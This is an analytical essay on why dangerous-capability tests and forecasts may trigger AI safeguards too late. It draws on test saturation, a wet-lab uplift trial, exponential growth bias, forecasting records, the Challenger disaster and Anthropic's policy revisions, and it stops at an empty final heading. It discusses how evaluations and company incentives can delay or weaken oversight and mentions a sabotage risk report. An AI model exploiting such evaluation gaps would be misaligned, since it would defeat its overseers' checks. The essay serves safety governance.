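Saturation affects tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They give it a set of questions that any dangerous model would pass, but that 20% of harmless models would pass too. If the model fails, they can rule out the danger. If it passes, the probability rises to 36%, because dangerous models are five times as likely to pass as harmless ones.

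Now suppose models have improved, and 95% of harmless ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%. A failure would still be informative, but almost no models fail any more, so evaluators learn almost nothing from the test.

Anthropic described this situation when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but the tests were not enough to argue strongly that it was high.

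The same thing can happen to a threshold built as an early warning. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint, doing a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This test was convenient in May 2025, but by February 2026 METR's estimate of the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle was about 12 hours, and a test at the two-to-eight-hour level could no longer rule out much. Cotra wrote at the time that it was really hard to tell different levels of capability apart in that range.

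A saturated test can delay the trigger indefinitely if a developer has to act only once somebody has shown that a model is dangerous. If the developer must instead act unless it can show that the model is safe, as in Version 2.2, saturation makes it act early, because the test can no longer show this.

### A laboratory trial of older models

Even watching people attempt the work can leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological materials, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time they end.

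One trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), came close to a safe version of the two-group experiment that Karnofsky described. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet.

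In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Each group had about 77 people, so the difference was four people against five, far too few to tell a small effect from none. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members got through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

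The paper appeared in February 2026, about half a year after the laboratory work ended. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how much better the newer models would have done in the same laboratory, and METR's doubling times for software don't measure this.

Slow trials are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. If a trial finds that an old model gives novices a lot of help, a stronger successor very likely does too, so the finding stays useful. A finding of little help is much weaker evidence about the successor. A company that treats last year's reassuring result as evidence about this year's model is being too optimistic, even if the trial itself was perfect.

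### Do tests exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics argue that a trigger based on test results fires too early rather than too late, because passing a test is much easier than causing harm. The trial partly supports them, since models that did well on biology questions did not clearly help novices finish the work.

The best numbers for this view come from ordinary office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, rather than METR's usual 50%. On real work this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, as Faisal reports, while the extrapolated figures were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam thinks that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work because they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can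 mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

If tests overstated every relevant ability by a factor of 33, the error would equal five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. That would more than cancel the evaluation lag in the worked example.

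This factor may not apply to dangerous capabilities. Naam extrapolated his benchmark figures from models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability. His real-world data concern research and engineering inside AI companies, where a model that fails one time in five is a nuisance. An attacker may accept a much lower success rate. If a model succeeds at breaking into a computer only 20% of the time, and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeated attempts are easy in hacking but harder in a laboratory, where each failure can take weeks and use up materials. The sceptics' argument is therefore considerably stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

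A constant exaggeration would also leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, real-world ability has a longer doubling time than 3.6 months, and developers have more time than METR's chart suggests. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, however, and models went from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year on METR's evaluation-design task, which is evidence against Naam's claim.

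Addressing the sceptics' complaint makes the lag worse, because the quick tests exaggerate most and replacing them with realistic trials adds months. A developer can partly avoid this problem by using quick tests to decide when to add safeguards and slow trials to decide whether it can relax them. Anthropic did something similar with biology in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The slow and ambiguous laboratory evidence therefore did not delay the safeguards.

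## How well people forecast exponential growth and AI progress

Growth in AI capability is hard to forecast partly because most people underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. They extend the curve as if it were closer to a straight line, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Since 2021, AI forecasters have often underestimated progress too, though sometimes for other reasons.

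### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the best-known experiment on how people forecast exponential growth. They showed participants a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants guessed the level in 1979, and others guessed when it would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. The correct answers were 25,000 and 1979. Teichman and Zamir report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022) that in some versions of the task, 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct level and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

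Going from 148 to 25,000 takes 7.4 doublings. Someone who guesses 2,500, a tenth of the right answer, expects only 4.1 doublings in the same five years, which implies a doubling time 1.8 times the true one. A planner who made the same mistake about AI would estimate a doubling time of 6.5 months when the true figure was 3.6. If a threshold were three doublings away, that planner would have the safeguards ready almost nine months late.

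Many participants did worse than that. Wagenaar thought people understood that the series multiplies but used far too small a multiplier. *Extrapolation of exponential time series*, a 1978 follow-up by Wagenaar and Timmers, expressed this as a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. The pollution series has a b of 1, so it grows 2.7-fold a year. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would expect it to grow 1.2-fold a year and reach about 400 in 1979. Even a straight line through the last two points would reach 613.

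More data did not improve people's forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same curves as three, five or seven points. Students who saw seven points gave estimates about a third as high as those who saw three, probably because the steps between neighbouring points were smaller. If this carries over to AI, a company that releases a slightly better model every few weeks may seem to be progressing more slowly than one that releases a much better model once a year.

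Hanjo Hamann pointed out in 2022 that the numbers in the 1975 experiment did not follow an exact exponential function, and that pollution need not keep growing exponentially, so participants could reasonably have expected the trend to change. Later experiments with other designs found the same bias. But AI progress, like pollution, need not stay exponential. Someone who expects it to slow may have a reason, such as a shortage of chips, and if they turn out to be wrong, they will have misjudged the conditions for growth rather than miscalculated an exponential trend.

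The bias also appears in household finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys in which Americans estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may well say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

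*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports studies run in March 2020, when American COVID-19 cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. A second study tested whether instruction could reduce this error. Some participants first read three sentences that warned them about the mistake and gave the doubling time. Reading these sentences reduced the error but did not remove it.

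In the third study, all participants knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and forecast the number of cases 15 days later. Those who forecast in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who made a single estimate, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

Earlier experiments had found no benefit from estimating step by step. Lammers and colleagues think their participants were more willing to learn because the threat affected them personally. It may also have helped that each step was exactly one doubling, so participants only had to double a number five times. *Intuition and exponential growth* also used an infectious disease, and described the same growth rate in two ways. Of the participants told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% were biased, and the group's median guess was 15,000 when the answer was about a million. Of those told that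 cases doubled every three days, 67% were biased, and the median guess was 256,000.

The type of chart also affects how well people forecast growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated growth most on ordinary charts and were nearly right on logarithmic ones, where every doubling has the same height. METR's practice of giving a doubling time is therefore useful for anyone who has to explain AI progress to a board or a regulator.

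Other remedies are less promising. Teichman and Zamir report that raising the reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect, and that calculators and spreadsheets did not eliminate the bias. Immediate feedback did help, and participants who predicted the next number in a series 100 times, seeing the right answer each time, were very accurate. When they had to make two predictions before seeing the answers, their errors were about ten times larger, though still small. AI forecasters often wait a year for an answer. Those who forecast badly may not suspect it, since *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people strongly overestimate their own accuracy on such tasks.

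### Forecasts of test scores

Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from participants on the platform Hypermind of AI scores on four tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to their forecast for June 2025. The MMLU score was also higher than forecast, and both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

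Exponential growth bias does not explain this very well, because a test score capped at 100% cannot grow exponentially for long. The forecasters missed one large advance, a Google model called Minerva, which raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. Google published the result on the day the forecast closed. If it had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much more accurate.

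The payments were small, about $20 per forecaster per question. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the score on MATH had reached 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's own median forecast, while the score on MMLU was somewhat above Steinhardt's median for that benchmark. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt attributed the experts' improvement partly to effort, since they now had to write down probabilities, whereas their earlier underestimates had been remarks in hallway conversations.

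The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

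The superforecasters did worse on AI. They had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, against 24.6% for the experts, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, for example. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Many superforecasters may not have known about recent AI results. Steinhardt notes that they first gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, because they had not taken Minerva into account.

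By 2025, forecasts of AI test scores had become quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and many worried about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table combines their median forecasts with Hypermind's first-year ones.

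| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Much too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Recognising actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too low |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
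| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking), 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Much too high |

The worst of the 2025 test forecasts was on hacking, the test most directly connected to a dangerous capability. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because the scores would attract attention.

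### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Respondents to Epoch AI's survey also forecast triggers, including whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Respondents gave chances of 60% and 65% to increases from low to medium for cybersecurity and model autonomy, which also happened. OpenAI made these decisions itself, partly as a precaution, so they do not prove that the models had the capabilities. But a team that planned its biological safeguards around the 30% forecast would probably have been late.

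A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030. Later testing with the nonprofit SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached this level in April 2025.

The respondents were wrong about what models could already do, so a better sense of exponential growth would not have helped them. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models matched the virologists. Models already did, so by the experts' own reasoning the higher figure applied. The experts may also have been wrong about how much such models raise the risk, since the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices.

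In 2026, some forecasters were surprised by estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who works on such estimates, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. In November, METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's forecast might still prove nearly right, since the top of his range equals the bottom of METR's. However, Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, the published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5. Some of those surprised in November could have revised their estimates in September.

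### When AI seems more useful than it is

The clearest case of the opposite error comes from METR's trial with software developers. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of nearly 40%.

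METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI no longer slowed developers down. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ranged from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time. The true savings were probably larger, because developers had held back some tasks from the study.

The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about today's tools, but developers may well still misjudge how AI affects their work. Those in the study had just done the work and were still wrong by 39 percentage points about AI's effect on it. This is a reason for caution when a company judges research speed by asking its staff. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold. Cotra's rough calculation from the pace of capabilities gave about tenfold, so the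 reports may be close, but they would be weak evidence without that calculation.

Researchers have predicted advances in AI too early since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. A company that had timed its safeguards to Simon's predictions would have built them decades too early.

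### Which questions produce which error

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on narrow tasks that a computer can score, but have more often overestimated it where AI has to be reliable over a long project, deal with many people or change how an institution works. Simon's earlier forecast about chess is an exception, because he expected success much too soon on a task that is easy to score.

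In January 2026, Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. Cotra (2026) scored these predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026*. In mathematics, AI systems had managed the easier task, a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and arguably the harder one, producing publishable research. But it was unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and a wedding for 100 was clearly out of reach. Cotra judged that milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. This estimate may be slightly too high, because AI could already have succeeded at a task by August but could not fail it until the December deadline.

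The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

Differences like this make it hard to compare the long-range forecasts of 2026. In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

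The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Beating professionals in all these occupations is harder than replacing AI researchers, and the panel answered in April and May, before METR's November findings. Both forecasts could therefore be reasonable, but a policymaker who used the panel's date to prepare for automated AI research might be more than twenty years late.

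If-then thresholds for hacking and automated AI research resemble the questions on which recent forecasts were too low. Biological weapons are a mixed case, because models answered the virology questions earlier than experts expected but have not clearly helped novices in the laboratory. The record therefore gives more reason to move forecasts earlier for hacking than for laboratory work, and moving them all by the same amount would be a mistake.

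### Do a few fast years prove a lasting bias?

The surprises since 2021 are less independent than they look. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, a result lands above the interval 5% of the time. Two independent results would both land above their intervals only 0.25% of the time (0.05²). But if the same advance in language models drives both scores, the probability could be as high as 5%. The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU were probably partly correlated, so together they are stronger evidence than one surprise but weaker than two independent ones.

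Forecasters have also learned from earlier errors. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress, and the forecasts for 2025 were much closer. A fixed bias would not easily explain that improvement. The misses of 2026 came after growth had sped up. Even without any psychological bias, a forecaster who extends the recent trend will predict milestones too late whenever growth accelerates and too early whenever it slows, so two or three years of acceleration would produce a run of errors in the same direction.

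A forecaster's revisions offer another test for bias. Unbiased forecasters should not be able to predict whether new evidence will move their dates earlier or later, because if they could, they would already have moved them. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests bias. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later at the end of 2025 and earlier in 2026, so its record does not show such a run.

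The evidence for a lasting bias is fairly weak for test scores, where forecasters get quick and clear feedback. It is stronger for dangerous capabilities because both surveys found underestimates and respondents to the second did not know what current models could do. Forecasts that are repeatedly late do the same damage to decisions about safeguards whether the cause is bias or a trend that keeps accelerating.

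### "No fire alarm"

Poor forecasts would matter less if everyone recognised the danger once it was close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) against relying on such recognition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

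Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful even when smoke has already provided evidence of a fire, because the alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

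He argued that no event would do this for AGI, because experts disagree about which signs would show that it was near. Even people about to make a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. In hindsight there were signs in both cases, but people did not know how to read them at the time.

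Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI specialists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a high score on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences. Within months, scores on that test rose unexpectedly, though not to that level. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for general agreement before preparing for AGI will probably wait until it is too late.

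The historical examples are persuasive evidence that progress can surprise experts, but little evidence of how often it does, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were surprised. Simon's chess forecast shows that an insider can also expect progress decades too early. Despite Fermi's doubts, the physicist Leo Szilard took the chance of a chain reaction seriously enough to help write the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, before anyone had produced one.

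Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She accepted that people in groups can be slow to react, but denied that they need anything like a fire alarm before they act. She argued that evidence and reasoning often build up until concern becomes respectable, that people can speed this up by speaking openly about their worries, and that waiting for one decisive event distracts from many smaller things that could help.

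Events since then support parts of both positions. In 2025 models made large gains on hard mathematics and OpenAI raised its biological risk level, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. But METR's report changed many people's forecasts, which suggests that a credible outside measurement can partly serve as an alarm.

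If-then commitments are an attempt to set an alarm in advance, which answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, but people can still disagree about whether it has gone off. In November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, while Cotra, reading METR's report, thought the company had already crossed it.

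## Risk judged by people who would pay for acting on it

In November 2026, Cotra and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had crossed its research threshold. Only Anthropic would have taken on new duties by concluding that it had. Most forecasters lose nothing by predicting bad news, but a company that declares a threshold reached may have to delay a product, spend heavily on security or stop training. Such a stake can lead people to lie about a risk, or to sincerely underestimate it.

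### Optimism about one's own risks

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were about 15% more likely to experience good events, such as owning a home, and about 20% less likely to experience bad ones. They thought they were 58% less likely to develop a drinking problem. They were more optimistic about misfortunes they thought people could control.

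Weinstein suspected that people know their own advantages and forget that others have some too. In a second experiment, students listed what affected their chances of eight events, and a different group read the lists. This reduced the readers' optimism but did not remove it.

Staff at an AI company similarly know their own precautions in detail but see little of their rivals'. Their comparisons can also affect formal decisions. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk other developers' systems already create.

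In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that Weinstein's method can find optimism where there is none. Suppose 5% of people will get a disease and everyone knows their own future. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to 3 (much more likely), 95% correctly answer −3 and 5% correctly answer 3. The mean is −2.7, so a perfectly informed group looks very optimistic. Small samples add to the problem, since a sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including nobody who will get the disease. The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, as some studies had found.

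Harris and Hahn showed that comparisons with the average person cannot settle whether people judge their own risks accurately. Their objection applies less to Weinstein's second experiment, because reading a list does not make an event any rarer. However, the experiment suggests that the students lacked information about other people, which is different from wishful thinking.

The objection also applies to companies that compare themselves with the rest of their industry. If eleven of twelve developers each posed one unit of risk and the twelfth posed ten, the average would be 1.75. The eleven could truthfully call themselves safer than average, but a regulator would still not know whether one unit of risk was acceptable.

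### Wishful thinking and false precision

Better evidence of wishful thinking comes from experiments in which people judge the same facts but have different stakes in them. Ziva Kunda reviewed this research in 1990 and called it motivated reasoning. She argued that people need a justification that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer, so they cannot believe whatever they like, but their wishes affect which memories they search, which evidence they look for and how strictly they judge it. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men, who had nothing at stake, showed no such difference.

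Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed the process more directly in 1992. Participants dipped a strip of paper in their saliva, believing it tested for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who were told that no change meant bad news took about 30 seconds longer to accept the result than those who were told it meant good news. About half of the first group repeated the test, compared with fewer than a fifth of the second.

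A company can make the same mistake by repeating only the tests with worrying results. This delays the trigger even if every test is fair, as does a rule that requires several passes in a row. Repeating these tests also reduces false alarms, so the staff have a respectable reason to do it.

In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and overprecision, or being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. In their experiment, 82 people took 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On hard quizzes people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others, and on easy quizzes they did the opposite. Overprecision, which shows up when people give ranges for quantities they don't know, was more consistent. In an older study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave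 1,000 ranges, each of which they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

Overprecision can delay a trigger even if the estimator's best guess is unbiased. Suppose the error in a capability estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling, and a company must act once there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. It should act when its best guess is 1.64 doublings below the threshold. If staff think the standard deviation is only half a doubling, they will wait until their best guess is 0.82 doublings below, when the real chance of a crossing is already 21%. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger is three months late. If the rule instead required action only when a crossing was more likely than not, underestimating the standard deviation would make no difference, but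 the company would act even later.

### The shuttle managers and their engineers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In cold weather, the rubber O-rings in a booster rocket had failed to seal a joint, letting hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, found that at NASA and its contractors, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

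This was the 25th shuttle flight. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, and the managers' implied 0.025%. One disaster is a poor basis for judging managers in general, because inquiries follow disasters, not successful launches. The whole programme, in which NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights (about 1 in 68), is a fairer test of the two estimates. The chance of two or more losses was 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'.

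The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

NASA had already relaxed its standards over several years. After earlier flights, engineers had found some O-rings eroded by hot gas. The design did not allow for any erosion, but managers came to accept it because the shuttles had come back safely. On one occasion they claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way through. Feynman replied that the erosion itself was a sign that something was wrong. He thought managers had gradually changed the criteria, often with logical-sounding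 arguments, to certify flights on time.

The managers therefore avoided a costly delay by judging the risk to be low and by changing what counted as acceptable, and AI companies can do both too.

### Why doubt settles on "not yet"

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy and led the 2026 rewrite, has described the pressure from inside the company. Under the old version, two of the higher thresholds, for biological weapons and automated AI research, were widely understood to require security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as severely.

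Declaring either threshold reached could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He reported feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

Such an admission is usually credible because it is embarrassing, but this one also supported removing an expensive rule, and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, has a personal stake in the company. Still, the argument that the incentive he describes exists does not depend on his word. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, note that a company has a reason not to declare that a threshold has been reached if doing so would bring very costly safeguards or a pause. They also describe a related problem with the old policy's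 escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if it was adding a lot, so that it could use the clause.

The incentive can delay a trigger without distorting anyone's estimate. Suppose declaring that a threshold has been crossed costs the company 1 unit and prevents all the harm from a real crossing. That harm would be 20 units, of which the company would bear 2. Society is better off if the company declares once the chance of a crossing exceeds 5% (1/20), but the company is better off waiting until the chance exceeds 50% (1/2). If the estimate has a standard deviation of one doubling, as before, waiting delays the declaration by 1.64 doublings, or almost six months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

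If the burden of declaring were 2 units, the company would never gain by declaring, even if it was certain. A stricter rule can therefore make the trigger less reliable unless somebody else can enforce it or make the company bear more of the harm. Karnofsky also thought the strict requirements had weakened Anthropic's preparation. The jailbreak defences it built for its first biological threshold were difficult but achievable, and people worked on them urgently. The requirements for the next level were so far from achievable that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope they would not have to meet the requirements soon.

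Anthropic's decisions partly fit this explanation. In May 2025 it adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards while still unsure whether they were necessary, and it later described their cost as reasonable. Its threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher was harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing increasingly required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. However, it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of what a crossing would have required, so the decision that the model had not crossed the threshold probably made less practical difference than it might seem.

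### A rule that changes as the threshold approaches

Anthropic had been revising its commitments since 2024. These are some of the main changes:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently leads to more testing, no longer directly to stronger safeguards | Looser |
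| October 2024 | Allows lower safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, where previously this took an extreme emergency | Looser |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help with state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from the required protection | Looser |
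| February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause | Looser |
| February 2026 | Requires regular Risk Reports that cover some internal models | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold | Looser |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has no financial stake in the company. Some of the changes were tighter and mostly added distant thresholds or reporting rules, but the looser ones mostly reduced what the company had to do before going ahead.

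The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic switched on the safeguards it concerned. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted to misuse a model was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one anyway. The argument is plausible, and the timing does not refute it. People examine a requirement most closely when they are about to apply it, so they would discover a real mistake then, but that is also when they have the most to gain from finding one.

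The July 2026 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), raises a similar question. Anthropic explained that the research threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. Its reason was that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady overall pace would not indicate.

### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

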